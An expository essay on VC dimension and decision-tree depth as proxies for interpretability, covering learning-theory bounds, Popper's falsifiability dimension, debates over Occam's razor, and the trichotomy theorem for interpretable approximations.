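# VC Dimension and Tree Depth as Measures of Interpretability, and Their Link to Human Understanding

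## What VC dimension, tree depth and interpretability mean

Machine learning theorists use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension and the depth of a decision tree to measure complexity. The VC dimension measures how varied a collection of yes/no rules is. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions a user may have to answer before reaching a verdict. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis defined the VC dimension in 1971 to study when a rule that fits a sample will also fit new cases, which had nothing to do with human readers. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, who study models that people can understand, have since used both numbers to define what counts as a simple model.

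In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a small decision tree for predicting whether a papaya will taste good, as an example of a classifier that is "very simple to understand and interpret". The buyer first looks at the colour. If it is outside the range from pale green to pale yellow, the prediction is "not tasty". Otherwise the buyer presses the fruit. The prediction is "tasty" if the fruit gives slightly under the palm, and "not tasty" if it is harder or mushier.

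It is not obvious how to tell whether a particular person has understood the decision tree. An examiner could describe a soft orange papaya and ask her for the verdict, why the tree rejects the fruit, or what change in the fruit would reverse the decision. The examiner could also take the diagram away and ask her to state the rule in her own words, or ask whether softness ever matters for an orange fruit. Someone may get the verdict right by following the lines with a finger and still be unable to answer the question about softness.

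### Concepts, classes and error

Learning theory describes the same tree without referring to a buyer. Let X be the set of all possible cases, here all papayas. A concept is a yes/no rule over X, and theorists treat it as the set of cases where the answer is yes. The papaya concept is the set of papayas that have the right colour and give slightly when pressed. A hypothesis class H is a set of rules from which a learner or tree builder may choose. The concept they want to capture does not have to be in H.

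How well one rule approximates another depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose a buyer skips the palm test and calls every papaya of the right colour tasty. Her rule and the full tree disagree only on fruit with the right colour and the wrong softness. If such fruit makes up a tenth of the stock at one stall, her rule has an error of 0.1 there. At a stall that sells only fruit of the right softness, its error is zero. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) defines the error of a tree T for a concept c as P(T △ c), where P is the distribution of cases and T △ c is the set of cases that lie in exactly one of T and c. A tree whose error is at most ε is an ε-accurate approximation of c under P.

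The concept c in this definition may be a machine's rule, such as a neural network that sorts loan applications. The error then measures disagreement with the network, so a tree can approximate the network perfectly and still make all the same mistakes.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

There are 2^m ways to label m cases yes or no. A class H of rules shatters the m cases if it contains a rule that produces each of these labellings. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily large sets.

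The textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* points out that a single shattered set of size d proves that the dimension is at least d, even if the class does not shatter other sets of that size, but proving that the dimension is at most d requires ruling out every set of size d + 1. Course notes from the University of British Columbia explain that larger sets do not need checking, because a class that shattered one would also shatter all its subsets.

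Thresholds on a number line are the easiest case. Let H contain all rules of the form "yes if x is below a". A single point gets a yes if a is above it and a no if a is below it. With two points, no threshold can give a no to the smaller and a yes to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1, even though H contains infinitely many rules. If H also contains the reversed rules, "yes if x is at least a", that labelling becomes possible and the dimension rises to 2. Intervals, "yes if x lies between a and b", also have dimension 2. They shatter two points, but with three points, no interval can contain the outer two without the middle one.

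A half-plane rule divides the plane with a straight line and labels one side yes and the other no. Half-planes can shatter any three points that do not lie on a common line, but they cannot shatter any set of four. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no half-plane can label one diagonally opposite pair yes and the other pair no. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no half-plane can label the corners yes and the inner point no, because any half-plane that contains the corners contains the whole triangle. The VC dimension of half-planes is therefore 3. Halfspaces, the same kind of rule in d dimensions, have VC dimension d + 1, so linear rules over twenty measurements have VC dimension 21.

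A class needs at least 2^m different rules to shatter m points, so a class of N rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N. The dimension can be far lower than this bound. For example, a class of a million different thresholds on the whole numbers from one to a million has dimension 1. A class with only one rule has dimension 0, however long and complicated that rule is, because it can give each case only one of the two labels.

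### Trees, depth and leaf count

A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests. Each internal node, starting with the root, holds a test that sends the case down one of two branches, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the classification. The depth of the tree is the number of tests on the longest path from the root to a leaf. The number of leaves equals the number of if-then rules needed to write out every path. The papaya tree has depth 2 and three leaves. If the colour is wrong, the papaya is classified as not tasty. If the colour is right, the papaya is classified as tasty when its softness is also right and as not tasty when it isn't.

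Conventions for tree depth vary. In one passage, *Understanding Machine Learning* counts the level of the leaves too, so a tree whose longest path has d questions has depth d + 1, while an exercise in the same chapter counts only the questions. Counting only questions better reflects the work a reader has to do. Under that convention, a tree of depth d with yes/no tests has at most 2^d leaves.

Some trees branch more than two ways. The University of Regina's teaching page *Factors Affecting Golf* explains the output of C4.5, a program that grows decision trees from data, on 14 recorded cases. The root of the tree tests the weather outlook and has three branches. Sunny leads to a question about humidity, rain leads to a question about wind, and overcast leads straight to a verdict. The tree has depth 2 and five leaves. A tree with only yes/no questions can express the same rule by asking "is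 it overcast?" at the root and "is it sunny?" below it. It still has five leaves, but its depth is 3.

Bressan and colleagues study H-based trees, whose tests all come from a base class H. They require H to be simple, by which they mean that it has finite VC dimension, and they measure the tree by its depth. How complex a single test can be depends on H. With thresholds on single measurements, a test might be "weight below 500 grams". If H contains all halfspaces, one test may compare a weighted sum of twenty measurements with a cut-off, and it still adds only one to the depth.

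A class of trees also has a VC dimension. A tree with k leaves divides the cases into k cells. If each cell contains one point, we can give the points any labels by relabeling the leaves, so the class of k-leaf trees shatters k points. Trees of unlimited size therefore form a class of infinite VC dimension. This argument proves only that the dimension for k leaves is at least k, although the chapter summary in *Understanding Machine Learning* gives it as exactly k. The dimension can be higher. With two measurements per case, trees with one test and two leaves already shatter the three points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), because a threshold on one measurement can separate any one of them from the other two.

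### Three things that people call interpretability

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. One is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Later surveys kept this idea and tied it to model size. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) gives complexity "a dominant place" in simulatability and requires that a person be able to reason about the model as a whole. According to *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), a model made of simple rules can still fail this requirement if it has so many rules that nobody could work out its decision by thought alone.

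Lipton noted that the simulatability of decision trees may come in two kinds, because the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of a path. A full binary tree of depth 20 has 1,048,576 leaves. A person can follow one case through it in twenty steps but cannot survey the whole tree. Depth limits the work of a single prediction, and leaf count is a better guide to the work of surveying the tree. Lipton also granted that "reasonable" time is subjective, though he thought human cognitive limits would keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He concluded that trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

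There is no settled way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that no specific protocol exists. The survey behind that paper counted how many multiple-choice questions about a formula's output people answered correctly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead ensures that standard decision trees are simulatable by limiting their maximum depth. Depth here is a proxy, a quantity that researchers compute from the model instead of testing people.

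Comprehending a whole model takes more than being able to simulate it. If the questions about the papaya were replaced with "is x₁₇ below 0.3?" and "is x₄ below 0.8?", the tree would still have depth 2, and anyone with the two numbers could reach the verdict as quickly as before. But they could not explain a rejection in terms that mean anything to a buyer, or notice that one of the tests is foolish. In Lipton's terms, models with anonymous features lack decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. Someone who comprehends the model can also say how it behaves across cases. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* came close to testing this in its survey, which asked what happens to a formula as one variable moves through an interval.

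A person can also understand one prediction but little else about the model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) calls this local interpretability and separates it from global interpretability, which concerns the trained model as a whole or its parts. The customer with the orange papaya only needs to know that the colour was wrong. That fully explains her case, even if she never learns that the tree also tests softness. Bressan and colleagues place their own work on the global side, but they use "interpretable" as a technical term that doesn't involve a human reader. Roughly, a concept is interpretable by H if shallow H-based trees can approximate it whatever the distribution of cases.

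### A class, a written form and a person

VC dimension belongs to a class of rules, depth to one written form of one rule, and comprehension to a person with a task.

We can't state the VC dimension of a tree without first choosing a class that contains it, as the papaya rule shows. If we describe each papaya by two yes/no features, right colour and right softness, there are four kinds of papaya. The class containing only the rule "right colour and right softness" has VC dimension 0. The same rule also belongs to the class of conjunctions over the two features, which has dimension 2. For each feature, a conjunction requires it to be present, requires it to be absent, or ignores it. The rule also belongs to the class of all 16 possible yes/no rules over the four kinds of papaya, which has dimension 4.

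A tree's depth can change while its rule stays the same. If we add an irrelevant question at the root, such as whether the fruit came in a crate, and attach a copy of the papaya tree to each branch, every verdict stays the same but the depth becomes 3 and the leaf count 6. If we instead add "right colour and right softness" to the base class as a single test, a tree of depth 1 is enough. Bressan and colleagues avoid the first problem by taking the smallest depth among all H-based trees that approximate the concept to within ε. This number does not depend on how a particular tree is drawn, but it does depend on H, the distribution of cases and ε.

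A claim that a decision tree's depth makes it understandable needs a premise about who is reading the tree and what they have to do with it. For example, a tree of depth 2 might classify papayas by their color and whether they give slightly when pressed. A fruit seller knows how that softness feels, but a customer who has never held a papaya does not. The same customer may easily explain why the tree rejected an orange fruit, yet struggle to list every kind of fruit it would reject.

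## The arguments for using these measures

One possible reason to measure interpretability by VC dimension or tree depth is that a learner who chooses from a small class of models needs fewer examples. Another is that a small class can be refuted by evidence. Tree depth has a more direct justification, since it counts the questions a person must answer. Both measures also make theorems easier to prove.

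### Small classes need fewer examples

In *Occam's Razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published the statistical argument for preferring simple hypotheses. They claimed that, under very general assumptions, this preference leads to rules that will probably predict future observations (Sterkenburg, 2023, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*).

The argument works by counting. Suppose a learner draws m labelled cases independently from some distribution and picks a rule from a finite class H that gets all of them right. Call a rule bad if its error on new cases exceeds ε. A particular bad rule gets one random case right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). This chance is no more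 than δ when

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the learner's rule has an error of at most ε, except with probability δ.

We can calculate this for complete decision trees over 20 yes/no features, in which every path has the same number of tests. A complete tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves. Each test can use any of the 20 features and each leaf can give either verdict, so there are 20^7 × 2^8 possible trees, or about 328 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is about 26.5. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is about 591 examples. A tree of depth 5 has 31 tests and 32 leaves, which raises the bound to 2,361. Each extra level roughly doubles the bound. The number of examples actually needed may be lower, because many of these trees express the same rule.

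The calculation assumes that the learner finds a tree with no mistakes on the sample, which is often impossible with real data. If the learner instead picks the tree with the fewest mistakes, the standard bound for getting within ε of the error of the best tree in the class is m ≥ (2/ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)). This gives 24,164 examples at depth 3 and 94,990 at depth 5.

Counting the rules does not work for infinite classes, such as thresholds on a line, so the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. Blumer and his co-authors explained this connection in papers from 1986 and 1989. In Sterkenburg's version, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best rule in the class, whatever the distribution, lies between two constant multiples of (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε². The lower limit means that a class of infinite VC dimension has no such guarantee at any sample size, so theorists had more than convenience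 as a reason to choose the VC dimension. For trees of depth 3, the dimension is at least 8, because they can shatter a set of 8 cases, one per leaf, and at most 38, the base-2 logarithm of the number of such trees, rounded down.

These calculations don't depend on whether anyone can read the rules. Twenty yes/no features allow 1,048,576 cases. Suppose we randomly shuffle the descriptions among the cases, keep that assignment fixed, and apply every depth-3 tree to each case's new description. The shuffled class has the same number of rules and the same VC dimension as before, so 591 examples are still enough. But to use one of the rules, a person would first have to look up the case in a table with more than a million lines.

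Judea Pearl's 1978 paper linked the credibility of hypotheses to their simplicity, but he wrote, as quoted by Sterkenburg, that simplicity played only an incidental role and that an arbitrary class with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. The online note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* illustrates this with a learner who has n examples and may choose only among computer programs whose serial numbers are primes up to n. Most of these programs have enormous serial numbers and must be long and complicated, but the guarantee still holds because there are only about n/log n of them.

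The statistical argument therefore supports using shallow trees when data are scarce. It also gives readers more reason to trust such a tree, but it does not support the claim that they will understand it.

### Falsifiability and Popper's dimension

If a class can produce every labelling of a set of cases, we learn nothing from finding a rule in it that matches the labels. A hundred different cases have 2^100 possible labellings, and the depth-3 trees can produce at most 328 billion of them, fewer than one in 10^18. Someone who claims that a depth-3 tree reproduces a neural network's decisions on those cases therefore runs a large risk of being wrong, whereas she would run no risk if the tree could have any depth.

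This resembles Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), Popper proposed a dimension for theories. A theory has dimension d if no set of d observations can refute it but some set of d + 1 can. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compared this number with the VC dimension and found that the two differ.

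Their example is the theory that a plane can separate women from men in a space whose axes are weight, height and waist size. The class of such separators has VC dimension 4, but the theory's Popper dimension is only 2. Three people are enough to refute the theory: a woman who measures 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, a man who measures 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, and another woman who measures 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. Their points lie on a line with the man in the middle, so no plane can separate him from both women. One arrangement of three points that the class cannot shatter is enough to keep the Popper dimension below 3, whereas the VC dimension depends only on finding one arrangement that the class can shatter. Adding more measurements therefore raises the VC dimension of flat separators but leaves their Popper dimension at 2.

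Popper's dimension and the VC dimension would agree for flat separators if we assumed that nobody observes three points exactly on a line. One could defend Popper this way, but Corfield and colleagues doubt that he had thought it through. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of 5, although three points on a line would strictly refute it. Even allowing for imprecise measurement, Corfield and colleagues put the number at 3. Popper also called sine oscillations simple, even though he equated simplicity with falsifiability and classifiers built from sine curves have infinite VC dimension.

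They also offer a more charitable reading, on which Popper was interested in a different activity. VC theory concerns a learner who passively receives cases and wants assurance about future cases from the same source, whereas Popper's scientist looks for an observation that would refute the theory. This explains why the two measures also disagree about extending a theory to more cases. Popper counts the extended theory as more falsifiable because it could fail in more places. The VC dimension of a class can only stay the same or increase when we add cases, and an increase would make the class less falsifiable. A later chapter, *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension* (2013), finds ideas closer to Popper's in the theory of membership queries, where the learner chooses a case and asks for its label.

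Someone who wants to know whether a tree matches a network can check in either of two ways. She can count the disagreements on a random sample of cases and use VC theory to judge how far to trust the count. Or she can search for a single case on which the tree and the network disagree, which may be better if she is worried about rare failures. Neither method tests whether she understands the tree. The shuffled trees from the previous example exclude exactly as many labellings as the ordinary ones, so they are equally falsifiable by the VC standard.

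### The dispute over Occam's razor

If simple rules were more likely to be accurate, choosing shallow trees to help readers would also improve predictions. Researchers disagree about whether learning theory supports this premise.

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor: that simplicity is a good in itself, and that if two hypotheses make equally many mistakes on the sample, the simpler one will probably make fewer on new cases. He rejected the second on the basis of "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that for every domain where the simpler hypothesis does better there is another where it does worse. He also thought that results like the one by Blumer and his co-authors proved less than people supposed. Sterkenburg quotes his objection that they apply only if someone picks a small set of hypotheses before looking at the data and, "by good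 fortune", one of them fits. These results also provide no way to choose that set.

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, attacked the 1987 result more directly. He proved a very similar theorem that, interpreted the same way, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" favouring more complex hypotheses, and concluded that the interpretation must be wrong. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, replied that Herrmann had left out key elements of what makes something an Occam algorithm, and that these elements rule out an Anti-Occam algorithm. But they describe Occam algorithms as a pragmatic base for practical methods, not as a failed attempt to justify the razor. So even if their reply succeeds, it does not restore the claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be accurate.

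Sterkenburg takes a position between the two sides. He agrees that the theory gives no reason to prefer a simple individual hypothesis, partly because a hypothesis that is short in one language can be long in another. But he argues that it does give a reason to prefer a simple class, meaning one with a low VC dimension. A learner who wants a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best rule in the class must choose a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. This justification is relative to the class, since even the best rule in it may be bad. A class with only one rule has dimension 0 and a perfect guarantee, but it leaves nothing to learn. The learner therefore has to use what she already knows about the problem to limit how far she shrinks the class.

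In a 2025 draft, also titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* but subtitled *Regularization*, Sterkenburg concedes that the advice to keep the class simple may hardly apply to modern machine learning, where practitioners start from rich, generic models. Sterkenburg instead considers Vapnik's structural risk minimization, in which the learner ranks several classes in advance and balances fit to the data against a penalty for richer classes.

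Suppose a learner considers trees of depth 3 and depth 5 over 20 features, and allots half of δ to each depth. If a depth-3 tree fits the sample perfectly, 605 examples are enough for an error of 0.05. If only a depth-5 tree fits, the learner needs 2,375. A learner who had considered only the depth-5 trees, as a single class, would need 2,361 in both situations. Giving shallow trees their own place in the ranking therefore reduces the number of examples needed by 1,756 if one of them fits, and raises it by 14 if none does. The learner could get the same reduction for the shuffled trees by ranking them first. We favor shallow trees because we expect real problems to have shallow solutions more often than shuffled ones.

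Critics have concluded that the preference for simplicity only helps if the world is simple. Sterkenburg discusses a 2022 paper by Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, whose bounds favour structural risk minimization when the data come from a simple class and ordinary error minimization when they come from a complex one. The philosopher John Norton goes further and treats simplicity as a stand-in for particular facts about the domain. Sterkenburg denies that the argument is circular in this way. He argues that a learner must trade some fit for simplicity to have the guarantees at all, whether or not the truth is simple.

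For interpretability, Domingos's other razor matters more. A bank may choose a shallow tree as its lending rule because its clerks can follow it, even if a deeper tree predicts better. No theorem about accuracy could show whether this choice is right, because the bank made it to suit its clerks.

### Depth counts questions

Tree depth has a clearer connection with people than the VC dimension does, because it limits the number of questions per case and therefore the time a person needs. If each question takes ten seconds, a tree of depth 5 never takes longer than fifty seconds. Depth is therefore directly tied to Lipton's simulatability, which requires that a person can finish in reasonable time. The VC dimension doesn't provide a similar limit, since a class of dimension 0 may contain one rule that takes a million steps to apply.

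The argument assumes that the questions take roughly equal effort. A halfspace test over twenty measurements can take twenty multiplications, nineteen additions and a comparison. A tree of depth 1 that uses this test is harder to work through by hand than a tree of depth 5 whose questions are all like "is the fruit green?". Depth can be a proxy for effort only once we have fixed a base class whose tests people find easy.

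Depth also describes the worst case, which may be rare. A checklist of ten questions, in which one answer to each question decides the case and the other leads to the next question, is a tree of depth 10 with 11 leaves. If each question decides half of the remaining cases, a clerk answers just under two questions per case on average. A complete tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves and always takes four questions. By depth, the checklist is much more complex, yet the clerk would work faster with it and an auditor would have fewer rules to read. Depth gives the right ranking for someone who needs a limit on every case, such as a nurse with two minutes per patient. A low limit also helps the auditor, who would have at most 8 rules to read at depth 3 and 32 at depth 5.

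### Combining rules

Theorists also favour these measures because combining rules increases them only by a bounded amount. Suppose one tree decides whether an applicant has enough income, another decides whether her credit history is good, and the bank lends only if both conditions are met. We can represent this policy as a single tree by attaching a copy of the credit tree to every "yes" leaf of the income tree. The new tree's depth is at most the sum of the two original depths. A similar construction gives the same bound for "or" and any other way of combining two verdicts. Swapping the labels on the leaves negates a rule without changing the depth.

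The VC dimension behaves less neatly, but it stays bounded when classes are combined. If the learner may choose a rule from either of two classes, with dimensions a and b, the combined class has dimension at most a + b + 1. For rules joined with "and", a bound follows from Sauer's lemma, which implies that a class of dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d labellings of m cases when m is at least d. Joining two rules from that class therefore produces at most (em/d)^(2d) labellings. When m is 10d, this is smaller than 2^m, so the combined class can't shatter that many cases and its dimension is below 10d. The actual dimension can be much lower. For example, an interval is the overlap of "x is at least s" and "x is at most t", each from a class of dimension 1, and intervals have dimension 2.

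Both facts help in studying H-based trees. A tree of depth k contains at most 2^k − 1 tests, so if the base class has finite VC dimension, the class of all H-based trees of depth k does too. Guarantees about sampling then apply to whole trees as well as single tests, but only if k is limited. Bressan and colleagues prove that, for H-based trees, concepts fall into three kinds.

This is a good reason to use the measures in proofs, but it is little evidence of how well readers understand a model. Suppose the income tree and the credit tree are complete trees of depth 3 with four "yes" leaves each. The combined tree has depth 6 and 36 leaves, made up of four "no" leaves from the income tree and four copies of the eight-leaf credit tree. A clerk who keeps the two original trees on separate sheets has only 16 leaves to read, and she answers the same questions for each applicant. She may well find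 the two sheets easier to understand, but both arrangements have depth 6.

### Leaving "interpretable" undefined

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) study the statistics of interpretability without choosing either measure. They start from a set H of classifiers and suppose that someone has judged each one interpretable or not. The interpretable ones form a subset, H_I. One way they mention to define this subset is to limit the size or depth of a tree. Another is to include only the image classifiers for which a group of people find the highlighted parts of the image sensible. The judgement may depend on the task and the audience, but it must not depend on the training sample. H contains written forms of classifiers, so one form of a rule may count as interpretable while another does not.

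They then ask how accuracy changes when a learner who minimizes mistakes on the sample must choose from H_I instead of H. The learned rule's error is the sum of the approximation error, which is the error of the best rule in the class, and the estimation error, which is the learned rule's additional error compared with that best rule. Restricting the choice can't reduce the approximation error, because every rule in H_I is also in H. For the same reason, the VC dimension of H_I can't be higher than that of H, which tends to reduce the estimation error. Which effect is larger depends on the amount of data.

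Let H be the complete trees of depth 5 over 20 features, and let H_I be the rules that trees of depth 3 can express, written with redundant tests where necessary. Suppose the best rule in H has an error of 0.04 and the best in H_I has an error of 0.10. With 2,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the bound from the counting argument limits the estimation error to 0.345 for H and 0.174 for H_I. The learner's total error is then at most 0.385 with H and 0.274 with H_I, so restricting the learner to H_I gives the better guarantee. With 100,000 examples, the limits fall to 0.049 and 0.025 and the totals to 0.089 and 0.125, so the restriction gives the worse guarantee. The actual errors may be much smaller than these upper limits, but the limits show how one researcher can find that interpretability reduces accuracy and another can find that it improves accuracy without either making a mistake.

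Dziugaite and colleagues note that a smaller class can have a weaker guarantee. Bounds on the gap between sample error and true error usually shrink in proportion to √(C/m), where C measures the capacity of the class and m is the number of examples, but they can shrink as fast as C/m when the class contains a nearly perfect rule. Suppose H has a capacity of 400 and contains such a rule, while H_I has a capacity of 100 and does not. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.04 for H and 0.1 for H_I.

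The restriction can also make learning harder for a computer. Their example, taken from *Understanding Machine Learning*, is the class of formulas that join three "and" clauses with "or", such as "(young and employed) or (married and not in debt) or (owns a house)". With n yes/no features there are at most 3^(3n) of these formulas. For 20 features, the counting bound gives 1,379 examples, which is between the figures for trees of depth 3 and depth 5. However, no algorithm can learn the class in polynomial time and return a formula of this form unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and most computer scientists believe they are not. The problem becomes tractable if the learner may instead return a long chain of "and"s over new variables, each standing for three of the old conditions joined by "or". With 20 features there are 64,000 such variables. The learner then needs on the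 order of n³ examples instead of n, and the formula it returns is probably harder to read.

The approach has the advantage that its conclusions hold for any definition of "interpretable" that divides the classifiers into two groups in advance. However, because the basic inequalities hold for every subset of H, they would still hold if H_I contained only the classifiers that people find hardest to read. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions are consequences of constrained learning in general, and that their model does not allow for people who disagree about what is interpretable or for judging interpretability one prediction at a time. A bank choosing between depth 3 and depth 5 can use their analysis to estimate how the restriction will affect accuracy, but it would have to find out from its clerks which trees belong in H_I.

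## What the theory of interpretable approximations proves

Bressan and colleagues studied when a small decision tree with simple tests can approximate a complicated rule, such as the output of a deep neural network. They fix the rule, a concept c, and a base class H from which the tests are built, then ask how deep the tree must be to approximate c within an error of ε. This depth can depend on the distribution of cases, because the builder may choose a different tree for each distribution. Their main theorem, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2024, is that if H has finite VC dimension, the required depth can behave in only three ways.

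### Approximable and interpretable concepts

A concept is approximable by H if, for every distribution and every ε above zero, some H-based tree of finite depth has an error of at most ε. The definition puts no limit on the depth.

A concept is H-interpretable if there is a function r such that, for every distribution, a tree of depth r(ε) is enough once ε is small enough. How small ε must be may depend on the distribution. The concept is uniformly H-interpretable if depth r(ε) is enough for every distribution and every ε.

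Bressan and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a disk in the plane. Let c contain all points within distance 1 of the origin. If H contains only vertical cuts, of the form "is x below a?", then c is not approximable. No vertical cut separates (0, 0), which is inside the disk, from (0, 2), which is outside it. If each point makes up half of the cases, every tree is wrong at least half the time.

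Adding horizontal cuts makes the disk approximable. The cuts can divide the area around the disk into a grid, and the tree can output yes in every cell that touches the disk. As the grid becomes finer, the yes-region shrinks towards the disk, and the probability that a point lands in the yes-region but outside the disk falls to zero. If H contains all half-planes, the tree can instead use a polygon drawn around the disk, with enough sides to make this probability as small as required.

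However, no fixed depth works for every distribution, even with half-planes. Suppose 10,000 points are equally spaced around the circle, and every second point is then moved outwards by a tiny amount. The points still on the circle belong to the disk and the others don't. If the shift is small enough, the points are the corners of a convex polygon, so a straight line can split the ring of points into at most two arcs. A tree of depth 5 contains at most 31 lines, which together cut the ring into at most 62 arcs. The tree gives all the points in an arc the same label, but their correct labels alternate, so it can be right on at most 5,031 of the 10,000 points. A deeper tree would do better here, but it would fail in the same way with enough points.

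The problem disappears if there is an empty margin around the disk, for example if no point lies at a distance between 1 and 1.1 from the origin. A regular octagon drawn around the disk has its corners at a distance of about 1.08, so it contains the whole disk and none of the points beyond the margin. A tree of depth 8 can test whether a point is on the inner side of each of the eight sides, and it makes no mistakes on any distribution with this margin. With a margin of 1% instead of 10%, the polygon needs 23 sides. In both cases the disk is uniformly H-interpretable, and the depth doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

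### The trichotomy

For every concept c and every base class H of finite VC dimension, exactly one of these cases holds:

- H-based trees cannot approximate c to arbitrary accuracy.
- H-based trees can approximate c to arbitrary accuracy, but no function of ε limits the depth they need across all distributions.
- There is a constant κ, which depends only on H and c, such that a tree of depth at most κ is enough for every distribution and every ε.

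The disk with vertical cuts is an example of the first case, the disk with half-planes of the second, and the disk with a margin of the third.

Surprisingly, the theorem shows that when the base class has finite VC dimension, no concept falls between the last two cases. The required depth cannot, for example, grow in proportion to log(1/ε) as ε shrinks. If a depth of 2^(1/ε) is always enough, then some constant depth is also enough. H-interpretable and uniformly H-interpretable concepts are therefore the same. Bressan and colleagues contrast this with supervised classification, where problems can be learnable in many different ways.

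If H has infinite VC dimension, they prove a weaker version. The first two cases stay the same, but in the third the depth may grow with the logarithm of 1/ε. Suppose that for every distribution some tree of depth d has an error of at most 1/2 − γ, where γ measures its advantage over guessing. Then the depth needed for an error of ε is at most

(d/(2γ²)) · log(1/(2ε)).

### From weak trees to an accurate one

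The proof first shows that if a concept c is H-interpretable, there is a depth d such that, for every distribution, some tree of depth d has an error of at most 1/4, which is better than guessing. Let r(ε) be the depth allowed for error ε, and suppose no such d exists. Then there is a distribution P₁ on which every tree of depth r(1/8) has an error above 1/4, a distribution P₂ on which the same holds for depth r(1/16), and so on. We can mix these distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Since P₁ makes up half of the mixture, every tree of depth r(1/8) has an error above 1/8 on the mixture. Likewise, P₂ makes up a quarter, so every tree of depth r(1/16) has an error above 1/16. The bound r therefore fails on the mixture at arbitrarily small values of ε, which contradicts the assumption that c is H-interpretable.

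The rest of the argument belongs to the theory of boosting, a family of methods for combining many weak rules into an accurate one, and would work with any error below one half. It starts from the assumption that, on every distribution, some rule in the class has an error of at most 1/2 − γ. Kearns and Mansour (1996) call this the Weak Hypothesis Assumption in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms*.

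The next step applies John von Neumann's minimax theorem to a game in which one player picks a case, the other picks a tree of depth d, and the second player wins if the tree classifies the case correctly. The Weak Hypothesis Assumption means that if the first player announces the probabilities with which she will pick each case, the second player has a tree that wins with probability at least 1/2 + γ. By the minimax theorem, the second player can do equally well without hearing the announcement, by picking a tree at random with suitable probabilities. A tree picked this way therefore classifies any given case correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ.

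Take three cases, 1, 2 and 3, and let the concept contain only case 2. The rule "at least 2" is wrong only on case 3, "at most 2" is wrong only on case 1, and "always no" is wrong only on case 2. Under any distribution, at least one case has probability at most 1/3, so the rule that is wrong only on that case has error at most 1/3. A rule chosen uniformly at random is right on each case with probability 2/3. A majority vote of the three rules is right on every case. For example, case 3 gets a yes from "at least 2" and a no from the other two.

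In general, the builder draws T trees from the lottery, where T is odd, and lets them vote. For a given case, there are 2^T possible patterns of right and wrong trees, and half of them have a wrong majority. If each tree is wrong with probability 1/2 − γ, each of these bad patterns has a probability of at most (1/4 − γ²)^(T/2). The probability of a wrong vote is therefore at most ½(1 − 4γ²)^(T/2), which is at most ½e^(−2γ²T). If the trees are more reliable than this, the vote is too. The bound falls to ε when

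T = ln(1/(2ε))/(2γ²).

This bounds the average error over all draws of the trees, so at least one draw produces a vote with error at most ε.

The builder turns the vote into a single decision tree by stacking the T trees like the bank's income and credit trees, except that every leaf gets a copy of the next tree. Each leaf of the combined tree gives the majority vote. The combined tree is at most d times T deep, which yields the logarithmic bound. In the example with three cases, "always no" requires no questions, so the combined tree has depth 2, with one question about whether the number is at least 2 and another about whether it is at most 2.

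### Where finite VC dimension enters

To get a constant depth, the builder needs a number of trees that does not increase as ε shrinks. The trees' vote therefore has to be right on all the cases at once, because relying on the average over cases would always leave an occasional wrong vote.

Uniform convergence provides such a vote. This principle is that, for a class of finite VC dimension, a large enough random sample gives nearly the right frequency for every rule in the class simultaneously. Here the sample consists of trees, not cases, and each case defines a rule that is true of the trees that classify it correctly. If H has finite VC dimension, this class of rules does too. The lottery gives each case a success rate of at least 1/2 + γ, so the builder only needs a sample of trees in which every case's success rate is within γ of its true rate. The number of trees needed depends on γ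 and the VC dimension of the class of rules over trees, not on the number of cases.

The argument so far covers a finite list of cases. For a general distribution P, the builder draws a long list at random from P and constructs a tree that classifies every case in it correctly. Trees of this depth also form a class of finite VC dimension, so if the list is long enough, a tree that fits it perfectly will have an error of at most ε under P. A smaller ε requires a longer list but not a deeper tree.

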